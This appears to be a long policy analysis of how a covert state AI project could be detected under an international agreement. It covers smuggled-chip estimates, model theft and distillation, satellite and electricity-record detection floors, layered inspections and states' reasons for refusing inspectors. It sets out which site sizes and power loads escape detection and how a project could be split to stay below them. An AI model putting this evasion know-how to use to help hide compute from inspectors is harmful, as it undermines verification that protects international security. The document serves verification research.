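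A bounding argument based on chips has five steps:

1. Estimate how many AI chips exist.
2. Subtract those whose owners are known.
3. Correct for smuggling, because sales records may still list a smuggled chip under its first buyer.
4. Judge how many of the remaining chips one project could gather.
5. Estimate what a project of that size could achieve, and how fast.

Analysts usually measure computing power in H100-equivalents, each equal to the power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Koopmanschap and Barten use data from Epoch AI, which had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million "chips" to the companies that own them. The unit is almost certainly H100-equivalents, because the total is close to Epoch AI's figure for the world stock in that unit.

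| | H100-equivalents | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Traced to an owning company | 15.7 million | 78% |
| Attributed to China as a whole | 1.12 million | 6% |
| Other small or unknown owners | 3.36 million | 17% |

The last two rows come to about 4.5 million, but a single hidden project could not plausibly be that large, because its owner would have had to gather every chip that analysts have not traced, including those of small cloud companies that advertise for customers. But a known owner may also use its chips for secret work. Epoch AI has identified the buildings that house just 15% of the total, although it looked only for large sites.

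### Smuggled chips

The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and later tightened the rules, which made smuggling profitable. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90% confidence, that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about 3% of the world total and about as much as the American laboratory xAI had at the time.

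Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. It began with court cases and press investigations, which together describe about 282,000 H100-equivalents that were allegedly diverted or missing. Two cases account for most of them. Prosecutors accuse employees of the American server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Courts have not yet ruled on most of these allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China.

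Epoch AI then had to guess what share of smuggling is detected. It chose a median of 25%, influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and considered anything from 10% to 80% plausible. A simplified calculation shows how much the estimate of total smuggling depends on that guess. Suppose that roughly half of the chips in the known cases, or 150,000 H100-equivalents, reached China.

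| Share of smuggling that comes to light | Implied total in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 80% | 190,000 |
| 25% | 600,000 |
| 10% | 1.5 million |

Epoch AI's full version, which treats each case separately, gives a similar range of 180,000 to 1.6 million, with a median of 530,000.

For its other estimate, Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers selling banned chips inside China by the number each one sells. Reporters had found dozens of dealers in 2024, some selling a few dozen chips a month and others filling orders for thousands. After adding an allowance for buyers who do not use dealers, Epoch AI got a median of 700,000 and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

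The two medians are close, which is somewhat reassuring, but the same chips may appear in both sets of evidence, once as they left a warehouse in Malaysia and again as they went on sale in China. Other published estimates add little independent support. The American think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. A later estimate from the newsletter ChinaTalk and Epoch AI's count of dealers both built on that work, so all three could share the same mistakes.

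The 1.12 million H100-equivalents attributed to China probably exclude smuggled chips, because that number is close to Epoch AI's estimate of what China bought legally or made itself. Adding smuggled chips gives China about 1.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 9% of the world total. The share is 7% with Epoch AI's low estimate of smuggling and 13% with its high estimate.

The safest upper limit assumes that one Chinese project has all of these chips, so an analyst can use it without knowing where any chip is. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* used this kind of argument about the years up to 2027. It assumed that China would pool almost all its computing power, that American companies would pool very little, and that the United States would keep enforcing its export rules badly. It concluded that the United States would keep its lead in computing power even under these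 assumptions.

A hidden project would have to use far fewer chips than China has, because Chinese companies need most of them for their own models and customers, and outsiders would notice if their services collapsed. If the government could secretly take a quarter of China's chips, it would have between 350,000 and 680,000 H100-equivalents. The quarter is an assumption, and nobody has good evidence for a better number.

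### What a chip count leaves out

Epoch AI counted only chips physically inside China. Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, which American rules generally allow. A rented data centre is a poor place for a secret project, because its foreign owner could notice unusual work or cut off access. A Chinese company's own data centre abroad would be safer. FDD (2026), another American think tank, says that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries have been able to buy advanced chips through a gap in the rules. It does not know how many they bought, but orders from South-East Asia surged over the previous year.

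Chips can also go missing before they appear in any sales record. The Chinese company Huawei reportedly used shell companies to obtain more than two million processor dies, the main silicon components of its AI chips, from TSMC. An analyst counting only Nvidia's exports would have missed them. Inspectors would have to follow each chip from the factory, as Koopmanschap and Barten's plan for tracking chips implies.

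Other purchases are visible but hard to interpret. ETO's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on thousands of procurement documents that China's military published over three years, and finds that the military is acquiring advanced American chips. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) describes purchases by Chinese universities, including one that has supplied a ship design institute owned by a state defence company. These documents show that chips reach military users despite the export rules, but they are a poor guide to the size of a covert project, because its managers would have good reason not to publish their orders.

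H100-equivalents can mislead because they measure only arithmetic power. Nvidia designed the H20 chip to comply with American limits on exports to China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts its arithmetic power at about 15% of that of Nvidia's H200, but the H20 moves data in and out of memory quickly, which makes it good at running trained models. IFP's *The H20 Problem* reports that three Chinese companies ordered 1.3 million H20s. That order is only about 200,000 H100-equivalents, because an H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100. That figure would be a fair measure of the chips' usefulness to a covert project that trained large models, but would understate it for one that mainly ran thousands of copies of an existing model to do research.

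### How much a determined state could hide

The AI Futures Project has made the most detailed public estimate of how many chips a state could keep out of an agreement. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the project reasons that governments could locate about 98.5% of existing chips, because they could use the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC to find most of the chips outside large data centres. Epoch AI has traced only 78%, but it had to work from public information, whereas the governments in Plan A can demand companies' records.

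A competent Chinese effort to divert chips, started a year before the agreement, could hold between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power "without the US getting unambiguous evidence of violation". This estimate comes from the AI Futures Project's supplement on covert projects, as quoted by a reader in the discussion of the group's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* (2026). *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the scenario's authors, gives a median of roughly 0.5% and says that a secret American project could probably divert a similar share.

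Several conditions come with these numbers:

- The range is an 80% interval, so the AI Futures Project itself allows about a 20% chance that the true share is outside it.
- It assumes that the United States carries out its side of the plan competently.
- It concerns unambiguous evidence, so American officials might have strong suspicions about a project of this size.
- It covers the diversion of chips, and does not allow for the chance that spies or inspectors find the project later.

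The smuggling figures are roughly consistent with the AI Futures Project's estimate of the share of the world's chips a state could hide. Plan A assumes a world total of about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, ten times the recent figure. If all the chips smuggled by the end of 2025 still worked then, they would make up between 0.15% and 0.8% of that total, well within the estimated range. Their share at the end of 2025, 3%, seems to exceed the range because the world total was much smaller.

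Measuring a hidden project by its share also has a weakness. The smuggled chips would be just as powerful in 2029 as in 2025, even though their share of the total would have fallen by nine-tenths. The share is the right measure if a covert project is dangerous only when it gets ahead of everyone else. But if it is dangerous once it can build a particular weapon or kind of AI, the number of chips matters instead, and building more data centres elsewhere does not reduce the danger.

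### From chips to speed

In one branch of the Plan A scenario, a covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has 200 million, and roughly half of them are used for AI research done in the open, which therefore has about 200 times as much computing power as the covert project.

The AI Futures Project's best guess is that if AI research had ten times less computing power, a rapid run of AI-driven progress would be about six times slower. Its 80% interval runs from 3.5 to 8 times slower. It does not say what would happen at a ratio of 200. If every further tenfold cut had the same effect, the slowdown would be

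6^(log₁₀ 200) = 6^2.3 ≈ 60.

Cutting computing power a hundredfold makes progress 36 times slower, and halving it again makes progress about 60 times slower. The covert project would then need about five years to make the progress that open research makes in a month. This is an extrapolation from the AI Futures Project's figure, not one of its results. The same calculation gives the slowdown for other shares of computing power.

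| Share of world computing power | H100-equivalents | Ratio to open research | Extrapolated slowdown | With 3.5 and 8 instead of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 200,000 | 500 | 125 times | 30–270 times |
| 0.25% | 500,000 | 200 | 60 times | 18–120 times |
| 0.5% | 1 million | 100 | 36 times | 12–64 times |
| 1.4% | 2.8 million | 36 | 16 times | 7–25 times |

The range in the last column is wide because a small disagreement about the effect of one tenfold cut grows with each further cut. According to the AI Futures Project, most of that disagreement comes from uncertainty about how fast AI software is improving now. There is also no strong reason to expect a rule about one tenfold cut to hold for two or three. A very small project might be unable to run some essential experiments, which would slow it further, or it might choose its experiments more carefully and lose less than the formula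 implies.

The AI Futures Project's conclusion is less reassuring than a 60-fold slowdown. According to Astral Codex Ten, the group calculated that a project with 1.5% of the world's computing power would need a little over a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That fits the bottom row of the table if open research was about a year from the same goal when the agreement stopped it. But in the scenario's branch with 500,000 H100-equivalents, the covert project also needs a little over a decade, while the extrapolation suggests about 60 years. This may be partly because a covert project can use ideas from open research. Its AI systems would also improve and speed up the rest of its work, which a constant slowdown does not account for.

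People who accept the estimate still consider hidden projects a risk. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* gives a roughly 20% chance that a covert project overtakes the other parties to the agreement or comes close enough to force them to respond. Its author worries more that the agreement will collapse for other reasons, which a colleague considers about 50% likely within ten years.

### Stolen models and copied answers

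The number of chips a project has limits how good a model it can train, but the project could still steal a better one. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, gets the result of that training without paying for it.

Suppose that each copy of a stolen model needs eight chips to run. A covert project with 500,000 chips could run 62,500 copies at once, while open research with 100 million chips could run 12.5 million. The project would have 1/200 as many AI workers, but they would be as capable as its rivals' best. If it stole the best model once a year, it would never be more than about a year behind. It would have difficulty getting ahead, because it could only steal models that its rivals had already built.

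The AI Futures Project treats preventing such thefts as an open problem. In its scenario, governments become confident in their defences by January 2030, and would otherwise keep AI development paused. The record so far is not encouraging. The Cipher Brief describes how a Google employee named Ding took the company's AI secrets. A Beijing company offered him a job as chief technology officer within weeks of the first thefts, and he later founded his own AI company in China. Google detected his unauthorised uploads in December 2023, long after they began.

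Laboratories could make theft harder. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* recounts that the US National Security Agency began requiring two people to approve sensitive actions, and monitoring its staff for unusual behaviour, after Edward Snowden leaked its secrets in 2013. Los Alamos went further during the Second World War. Its scientists lived on the site and had little contact with the outside world, but Soviet spies still got the bomb design out.

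A project can also learn from a rival's model without stealing it. In distillation, developers ask a stronger model many questions and train their own model on its answers. According to written testimony by Yusuf Mahmood, OpenAI told a US House committee in February 2026 that Chinese companies were doing this with "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines". Mahmood argues that distillation lets them produce nearly leading models without costly innovation. OpenAI has a commercial interest in stopping the practice, but ETO's analysis of procurement documents supports part of its claim. The analysis finds that the Chinese military is buying models distilled from American ones or trained on American chips.

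Distillation works only if the copier can query the stronger model, so a company can prevent it by keeping the model internal. A distilled model also mostly learns what its teacher can already do. The AI Futures Project has listed ways to limit distillation, but it asks other researchers for a better estimate of how much a covert project could gain from it.

The public race between the United States and China suggests that these shortcuts help a great deal. China had about 9% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If a tenfold disadvantage made progress six times slower and Chinese laboratories had to discover everything themselves, they would fall ten months further behind every year. Their best public model was only about three months behind in December 2026. The comparison is imperfect, because American computing power is divided between several competing companies, and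 no Chinese laboratory has to match all of them combined. But it suggests that a shortage of chips slows a follower much less than it would slow a leader.

### Leaked and new algorithms

RAND reports that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023 as algorithms improved. Offsetting a 200-fold disadvantage in computing power would take between seven and eight halvings. If the trend continued and the covert project learned of each improvement, it could match any given model about five years after open developers trained it. With 1.4% of the world's computing power, it would need about three and a half years.

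In an ordinary race, open developers would keep advancing while a covert project tried to catch up. Under Plan A, they pause for several years in the mid-2030s, which would give the covert project time to close the gap. The AI Futures Project therefore wants most progress under the agreement to come from building more data centres, which inspectors can guard, and as little as possible from new algorithms, which spread easily.

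*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* estimates how much progress would reach covert projects under the plan's rule that companies publish their research, and under two more secretive rules.

| Research rule | Algorithms and data leaked | Model weights leaked | Total progress leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies publish their research but protect model weights | 67% | 10% | 38% |
| Isolated auditors see the research and publish safety findings | 47% | 1% | 24% |
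| Isolated auditors can send out almost nothing | 14% | 0.1% | 7% |

The totals are averages, because the author assumes that half of all progress comes from algorithms and data and half from the computing power used in training. (The essay's heading describes the first set of percentages as the share defended, but the totals are correct only if it is the share leaked.)

A covert project could gain far more from leaks than from its own work. If open research makes a year of progress and 38% of it leaks, the covert project gains about four and a half months. Its own work, at a sixtieth of the speed, would add six days. Stricter secrecy would cut the gain from leaks to less than a month, but would also leave outside researchers with almost no information about whether the official projects were safe.

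Leaks bring a secret project closer to the leaders, but it would need a discovery of its own to overtake them. A small project can run fewer experiments, so it is less likely to make one, especially if most useful algorithms depend on very large experiments. The AI Futures Project lists whether they do as a question for further research, and asks how much progress would slow if governments restricted only the largest experiments. Until someone answers this question, a chip count can show that a breakthrough in a hidden laboratory is unlikely, but cannot rule one out.

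### Weapons that need few chips

The estimates above are for a project to build the most advanced general AI. A state might want something narrower, such as a system for breaking into computer networks, tracking submarines or designing a pathogen. If 5,000 H100-equivalents were enough for one of these, a state could build it with 1% of the chips in the worked example, and could take them from a university or an ordinary company. No count of the world's chips is accurate enough to show that so few are missing.

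It is much less clear whether such a weapon would be decisive, because its owner would still need visible military hardware to disarm a nuclear power. The AI Futures Project has not decided whether the United States and China should agree to ban "superweapons" developed with AI. A ban would reward a state that built them secretly, while allowing them could lead to an arms race that destroys the world.

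Chip counts will also become less useful if algorithms and chips keep improving. Astral Codex Ten warns that a system that needs a city-sized data centre today might later need only the computers of a university department, and that countries that distrust each other could then no longer rely on an agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten think that if a dangerous project needed far less computing power than it does now, inspectors would first become unable to find chips that a state had already hidden, because small facilities look like ordinary buildings and there are many more buildings to check. They think inspectors could still track new chips from the factory and watch declared data centres.

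## How small a project can satellites and inspectors find?

Sales records can show that chips are missing, but a government usually has to find the building that holds them to stop a covert AI project. A detection method's floor is the smallest facility it can reliably find. For satellites, the best public estimate of this floor is a site with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which uses about 10 megawatts (MW) of electricity. Inspectors with accurate electricity records might find sites several hundred times smaller.

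### What gives a data centre away

Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, and large sites need outdoor equipment to remove it. In satellite pictures, cooling towers look like blocks topped with fans several feet across, and air-cooled chillers look like rows of long boxes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* also lists electrical substations, lines of backup generators and, at some sites, gas turbines with round exhaust stacks as signs of a data centre. A big flat-roofed building with lorry bays but none of this equipment is probably a warehouse.

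Researchers at Epoch AI estimate how much power a data centre uses by counting and measuring its cooling fans. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, the real cooling capacity can be twice or half the estimate. For xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis, the method gave a range of 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published figure of 300 MW.

A data centre's construction is easier to follow than its operation. Most data centres take 18 to 30 months to build, and pictures taken before the roof goes on can show how many rows of equipment the hall will hold. In April 2025 the developer Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete, but a satellite picture from that month shows unfinished foundations. Around the same time, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus data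 centre, although the company had been offered permits for only 15.

In both cases the analysts already knew where to look. The Federation of American Scientists warns that satellite pictures are poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch, even those of 50 to 100 MW or more, because many look generic. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a search that starts from news, satellite pictures and the group's earlier research. A covert project would try to stay out of the news, so Epoch AI's success with commercial sites is weak evidence of how many secret ones it would find.

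A data centre also needs people to deliver, wire and repair its equipment. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) estimates that a technician has to work on each group of 16 chips about once a year. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips would need about 625 repairs a year, or nearly two a day. Any technician, electrician or supplier might reveal the project, and a smaller site needs fewer of them.

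*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods of checking compliance by how much help they need from the suspected country. The main ways of finding a hidden site differ widely in how much help they need.

| Method | What it can reveal | What the inspected state has to allow |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites | Cooling equipment, substations, construction | Nothing |
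| Aircraft and drones | The same, in finer detail | Flights over its territory |
| Electricity records | Heavy, steady use of power | Access to power companies' data |
| Vibration and sound sensors | Fans and compressors, even underground | Equipment close to the site |
| Interviews | What staff know | Access to staff |
| Inspections | The chips themselves | Entry to buildings |

A state can also place sensors or recruit informants without permission, but it risks a crisis if its rival finds out. Koopmanschap and Barten see vibration sensors as a way to confirm a suspicion about a particular site, because nobody could put them everywhere.

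### The 10-megawatt floor

Koopmanschap and Barten put the smallest site that satellites can detect at 10 MW because cooling towers, which can give a site away, make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 MW. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside such a small building is odd enough to notice.

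A site a tenth as large can use air-cooled chillers like those at hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits into a 12-metre container, and its cooling units look like those on 43% of American commercial buildings. Sharper pictures from aircraft do not help much, because nothing about these sites looks unusual.

Joshua Clymer carried out the main test of this reasoning by building a classifier, a program that decides whether a building is a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which used 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The sample included none between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the classifier could start to fail anywhere in that range.

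Four misses are also too few to show that small sites are undetectable. A method that spotted 40% of them would still miss four in a row about 13% of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure rests on this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

Searching a whole country is harder than classifying a sample. The United States has about 5.9 million commercial buildings. If a classifier wrongly flagged one ordinary building in 1,000, analysts would need to check about 5,900 false leads. This may be why the Federation of American Scientists is more pessimistic about finding much larger sites than Koopmanschap and Barten are about finding 10 MW ones. Koopmanschap and Barten, too, would use satellites mainly as a first filter and check the results by other means.

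The floor also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a state is doing so, Koopmanschap and Barten think observers cannot rule out a facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they expect one near the top of that range to be hard to hide. They say researchers have hardly studied the question. The covert project in the Plan A scenario has 500,000 H100-equivalents, so it would have to be split across at least five sites to stay within that range.

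How much a site at the floor could do depends on how long it runs. Analysts measure the size of a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ by outside estimates. If chips work at 40% of their rated speed, as Parshall assumes, a single site would need about this long:

| H100-equivalents | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
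|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 4 hours | 1.5 days | 2 weeks | 5 months |
| 10,000 | 1.5 days | 2 weeks | 5 months | 4 years |
| 1,000 | 2 weeks | 5 months | 4 years | 40 years |
| 100 | 5 months | 4 years | 40 years | 400 years |

A site too small for satellites to find reliably could therefore train a model on the scale of GPT-4 within a year, but a run of 10²⁷ operations would take too long to be useful.

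### What electricity records add

Koopmanschap and Barten doubt that electricity records would reveal small sites. They think a load of 100 kilowatts (kW), enough for about 100 H100-equivalents, would resemble that of any medium-sized business with refrigerators or night shifts. The United States has millions of medium-sized businesses.

Parshall reaches a more optimistic conclusion by also looking at how power use varies over the day. Most businesses close at night, so their average use is about half their peak, whereas AI chips in training run around the clock. In one set of 796 measured buildings that used more than 50 kW on average, only six averaged more than 90% of their peak in a typical month. If the same share held for all 492,000 American commercial buildings that use that much power, inspectors would have about 3,700 to visit. The sample was not representative, and a national model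 of building energy use suggests they would have fewer than ten.

Parshall concludes that inspectors could usually identify a site with as few as 16 H100s if it had its own electricity meter. With cooling, such a site uses about 26 kW, the same as 20 American households.

Power companies have found hidden loads of this size. In British Columbia, BC Hydro compared the electricity leaving its substations with the total on its customers' meters, and used the difference to locate cannabis growers who were stealing power. Parshall estimates that a typical grower used 20 to 40 kW. BC Hydro cut annual theft by more than 80%.

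BC Hydro, however, wanted to catch the thieves and could trust its own instruments. A government running a covert AI project would not want it found, and foreign inspectors could not trust its power companies' figures. Parshall's result applies to a country policing private companies at home, with reliable data. Between rivals, inspectors would need their own meters on the other country's grid, which a country that objects to intrusive access would probably be reluctant to allow.

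### Combining several methods

Since every method has gaps, most proposals combine several. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six layers of verification, each of which could eventually check compliance on its own:

1. Security features inside AI chips record what the chips do.
2. Devices attached to the network intercept data passing between chips.
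3. Sensors measure physical signs of activity, such as power use.
4. Whistleblower programmes encourage staff to report violations.
5. Inspectors interview staff.
6. Intelligence agencies gather information by their usual means.

Satellite pictures only supplement the other methods in this scheme. Much of the technology for monitoring chips does not exist yet or has not been tested against a determined cheat. The layers that rely on people could start much sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work. The scheme is meant to catch projects that use thousands of chips for several months, not very small ones.

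In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue that physical access can often make up for missing technology. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Scher and Thiergart expect tracking chips to be more reliable than searching for secret sites, partly because developers can now train one model across several locations.

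Inspectors would also have to check what the known chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart suggest that each data centre keep a record of its work and show that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run. The records would have to be precise, because if a centre with 10,000 H100s could not account for 5% of a year's work, that would equal 500 chips running all year, enough for a run of about 10²⁵ operations.

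A state that wants to cheat will choose the method least likely to be detected. If a verification system catches 95% of false claims about known data centres but only 30% of hidden data centres, the state will build a hidden one, and the system's real detection rate will be 30%.

Several weak layers can still add up to a strong check if they are independent. If each of six layers has a 40% chance of exposing a covert project, the chance that all six miss it is

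0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 5%,

so together they find it 95% of the time. But suppose there is a 20% chance that the project lies in a blind spot common to all six. The detection rate then falls to 0.8 × 95% = 76%, and no number of extra layers of the same kind could raise it above 80%. A government that began with a 5% suspicion and heard nothing from any layer should put the probability of a project at about 0.2% if the layers are independent, but at 1.2% if they share the blind spot.

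Some of the layers that Baker and colleagues call "largely independent" could fail together. Whistleblower programmes and interviews, for example, both depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A small site is harder to find with either satellites or electricity records, though Koopmanschap and Barten treat the two as independent. Likewise, more checks on Iraq's declared material at Tuwaitha would not have uncovered its secret enrichment elsewhere.

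Extra layers also produce more false alarms. If each of six layers has a 5% chance of a false alarm in a year, the chance of at least one is 26%. If a government waited until two layers agreed, the chance of a false alarm would fall to 3%, but it would detect only 77% of real projects instead of 95%.

### A significant quantity of computing power

IAEA inspectors must be able to notice when a "significant quantity" of nuclear material goes missing. The agency defines this as roughly the amount from which someone might make a nuclear bomb, or 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. It aims to detect a diversion within one month for material that is nearly ready for a weapon, three months for plutonium still in spent fuel, and a year for natural or low-enriched uranium. Its target detection probability is about 90%, according to Allison and Herzog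 (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*.

These figures let the agency plan how often to visit a site and how many cameras and seals to use, but they do not guarantee that it can meet the goal. In Iran, inspectors lost track of uranium enriched to 60% that contains more than ten significant quantities.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) presents the IAEA as a model for controlling AI. It credits the agency's mix of inspections, cameras, satellite images, material records and environmental samples with uncovering Iran's secret enrichment plants in the early 2000s. But an Iranian opposition group publicly identified the Natanz plant in August 2002, months before inspectors first visited it. AI also has no equivalent of environmental sampling.

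An AI version of the standard would need a quantity, a deadline and a detection probability. Proposals differ widely on the quantity. Among those Koopmanschap and Barten compare, the largest permitted training run ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* sets the limit at 10²⁵ operations. The strictest proposal, from researchers at MIRI, also requires owners to register any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, about 1/600 of the size that satellites can reliably find.

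The computing power needed for a given AI capability keeps falling, whereas the plutonium needed for a bomb hardly changes from year to year. RAND measured a halving every eight months. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁷ operations today would take a hundredth as many, 10²⁵, in about four and a half years. An agreement might slow this down by restricting research. Parshall uses an estimate that algorithms would improve by 50% a year under a strict agreement, in which case the same fall would take about 11 years.

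Parshall sets the deadline for inspectors to find a covert training run by asking how long a run can last before it stops being worthwhile. A developer who starts a very long run will be overtaken by one who starts later with better chips and methods. At recent rates of progress, the limit is about four and a half months. Under a strict agreement it would be about two years, so Parshall uses two years as the deadline.

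Parshall then calculates how many random inspections would give a 95% chance of finding at least one part of a project spread over sites of 16 H100s each. Roughly 235,000 places in the United States might hold such a site.

| Size of training run | Sites needed | Inspections a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ operations | 1,235 | 284 |
| 10²⁶ operations | 124 | 2,796 |
| 10²⁵ operations | 13 | 24,112 |

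A project that needs less computing power uses fewer sites, so inspectors have to search many more places to find one. The American workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year, so a large country could manage even the number in the last row. But at the MIRI researchers' limit of 10²⁴ operations, a project would need only two sites, and the same arithmetic gives about 90,000 inspections a year. These figures hold only if inspectors may enter any building they choose and always recognise the chips. If they missed the chips half the time, they would need about twice as many inspections.

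As with the threat of sabotage, the detection probability needed to deter a cheat depends on what the cheat stands to gain. If the gain is nine times the penalty, inspectors need a 90% chance of catching the cheat, and if it is 19 times the penalty, they need 95%. A state that expected a decisive capability might accept even worse odds, and inspectors cannot know how much it expects to gain.

### When AI helps both to hide and to find

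AI may help states to conceal weapons programmes and help inspectors to search for them. Allison and Herzog model the effect on nuclear programmes over ten years. Their score for the ability to hide a programme starts at 20 and rises smoothly towards a ceiling of 120, because companies improve AI continuously for commercial reasons. Their score for the ability to detect one starts at 50 but rises in steps, because governments tend to improve detection only after a crisis. In the basic version of the model, the detection score rises by five points in year three and four more in year seven.

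If G is the hiding score minus the detection score, the chance of detecting a programme is

0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(0.4G)).

Allison and Herzog assume that detection is 98% likely when the detectors are ten points ahead, 12% likely when they are ten points behind, and never less than 10% likely. They also assume that a state somewhere in the world starts a secret nuclear weapons effort about once every 20 years.

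They then vary how quickly the ability to hide improves. In one version, governments invest early in detection, which improves by 12, 10 and 10 points in years one, three and six. In another, up to four times as many states try to build a bomb once hiding becomes much easier than detection. The table gives the chance that at least one programme goes undetected.

| Time for hiding ability to double at first | Basic version | Better detection | More attempts | Better detection and more attempts |
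|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 16% | 0.3% | 16% | 0.3% |
| 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Nearly all the risk comes after hiding overtakes detection. In the basic version, that happens after about six years if hiding ability doubles every three years, but after 13 months if it doubles every seven months. In the faster case, better detection delays this by only four months, which makes almost no difference unless more states are tempted to try. Allison and Herzog conclude that if AI advances this quickly, governments would gain more from restricting access to the technology or reducing states' reasons to want a bomb.

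The percentages themselves deserve little weight. Allison and Herzog chose the scores as plausible starting points and say that the model is not a forecast. Its opening gap of 30 points makes detection almost certain today, which is hard to reconcile with the years that Al Kibar and Iraq's enrichment work stayed hidden. To support their rate of one attempt every 20 years, they cite the four secret programmes exposed since 1991, but this count excludes any that remain undiscovered.

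Their point about timing is stronger, and it also applies to covert AI projects. The computing power needed for a given capability falls steadily, while inspectors gain new powers only when governments agree to grant them. After the discovery of Iraq's enrichment programme in 1991, the IAEA took six years to adopt a model agreement giving its inspectors wider access. If algorithms kept improving at the rate RAND measured, the computing power needed for a given AI capability would fall by a factor of about 500 in six years.

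## Why do states refuse inspections that could settle the doubt?

Inspectors could find much smaller AI projects than satellites can, but only if the suspected country lets them in. Countries often refuse, even when they have nothing forbidden to hide. Between 1958 and 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried to ban all nuclear tests, and failed partly because they could not agree on a handful of inspections a year.

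### Two limits on access

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states refuse inspections because inspectors also see things that would help an enemy. A visit to check that a military base holds no banned weapons may also show how best to attack it. They point out that fear of cheating alone does not explain why arms agreements are rare. Without the risk of exposing such information, a country could prove its good behaviour by letting inspectors look everywhere. Its rival would no longer have to trust it, and both would save the cost of an arms race.

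An agreement therefore has to meet two conditions:

1. Inspectors have enough access to make cheating a bad bet.
2. They do not learn so much that their own government would rather exploit the information, by attacking or by building more weapons, than keep the agreement.

Suppose inspectors' chance of finding a secret weapons programme equals the share of possible hiding sites they may enter. The country gains 60 if it cheats unnoticed and loses 40 if inspectors catch it. It will comply only if inspectors may enter at least 60% of the sites, because at 60% the expected loss from cheating (0.6 × 40) equals the expected gain (0.4 × 60).

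The other government would lose 40 points if it broke the agreement and attacked without inside information. If each percentage point of access reduces that loss by half a point, it would gain from attacking once access exceeds 80%. That threshold falls to 40% if each percentage point of access reduces the loss by a full point.

| Situation | Access needed to prevent cheating | Most access that is safe | Result |
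|---|---|---|---|
| Few other secrets at the sites | 60% | 80% | Agreement with inspections |
| Many other secrets at the sites | 60% | 40% | No agreement |
| Many other secrets, but spies and satellites already catch 60% of cheating | None | 40% | Agreement without inspections |

If inspections revealed nothing except whether a country was complying, two governments in Coe and Vaynman's model could always reach an agreement, even over a decisive weapon that one of them could build quickly. With perfect monitoring, the other government would learn of any cheating at once and be no worse off than if it had never signed. The result assumes that inspectors can see everything and seldom raise false alarms. If false alarms were common, a country could face punishment even when it complied, so it would have less reason to comply.

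### Where secrets blocked inspections

The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited battleships without inspections, because shipyards took years to build them in full view. Limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspectors, since factories could switch quickly from civilian to military aircraft. France insisted on inspections so that it could watch Germany, but Britain refused them. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that some British stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which was tolerable only while other countries did not know. A rival that took Britain's refusal as a sign of secret rearmament would have been wrong, because Britain was hiding weakness.

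Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office that had concealed his weapons programmes also ran his personal security. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved sites of this kind. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Coe and Vaynman draw on research by Gregory Koblentz, who finds no evidence for the common view that Saddam kept others guessing to deter Iran.

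They also argue that without this danger Iraq would have accepted full inspections and there would have been no war. The claim about war is doubtful, because the United States invaded shortly after inspectors had reported no sign of a revived nuclear programme.

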